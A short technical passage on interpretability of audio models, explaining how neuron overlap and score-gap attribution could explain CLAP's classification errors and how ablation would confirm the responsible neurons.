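Neuron overlap can also be measured in audio models, for tasks such as recognising speech, music and environmental sounds. CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, classifies a recording by comparing its embedding with those of texts such as "a dog barking". The score gap therefore has the same meaning as for images, and researchers could divide it among units wherever CLAP's embedding splits into a sum. Overlap measured in another kind of audio model, such as one that transcribes speech, would not explain CLAP's errors, because that model does not compare recordings with class names. To explain them, the lists compared for overlap would have to contain the CLAP neurons with the largest shares of the score gap on misclassified recordings, and ablation would have to confirm that these neurons produce the errors.
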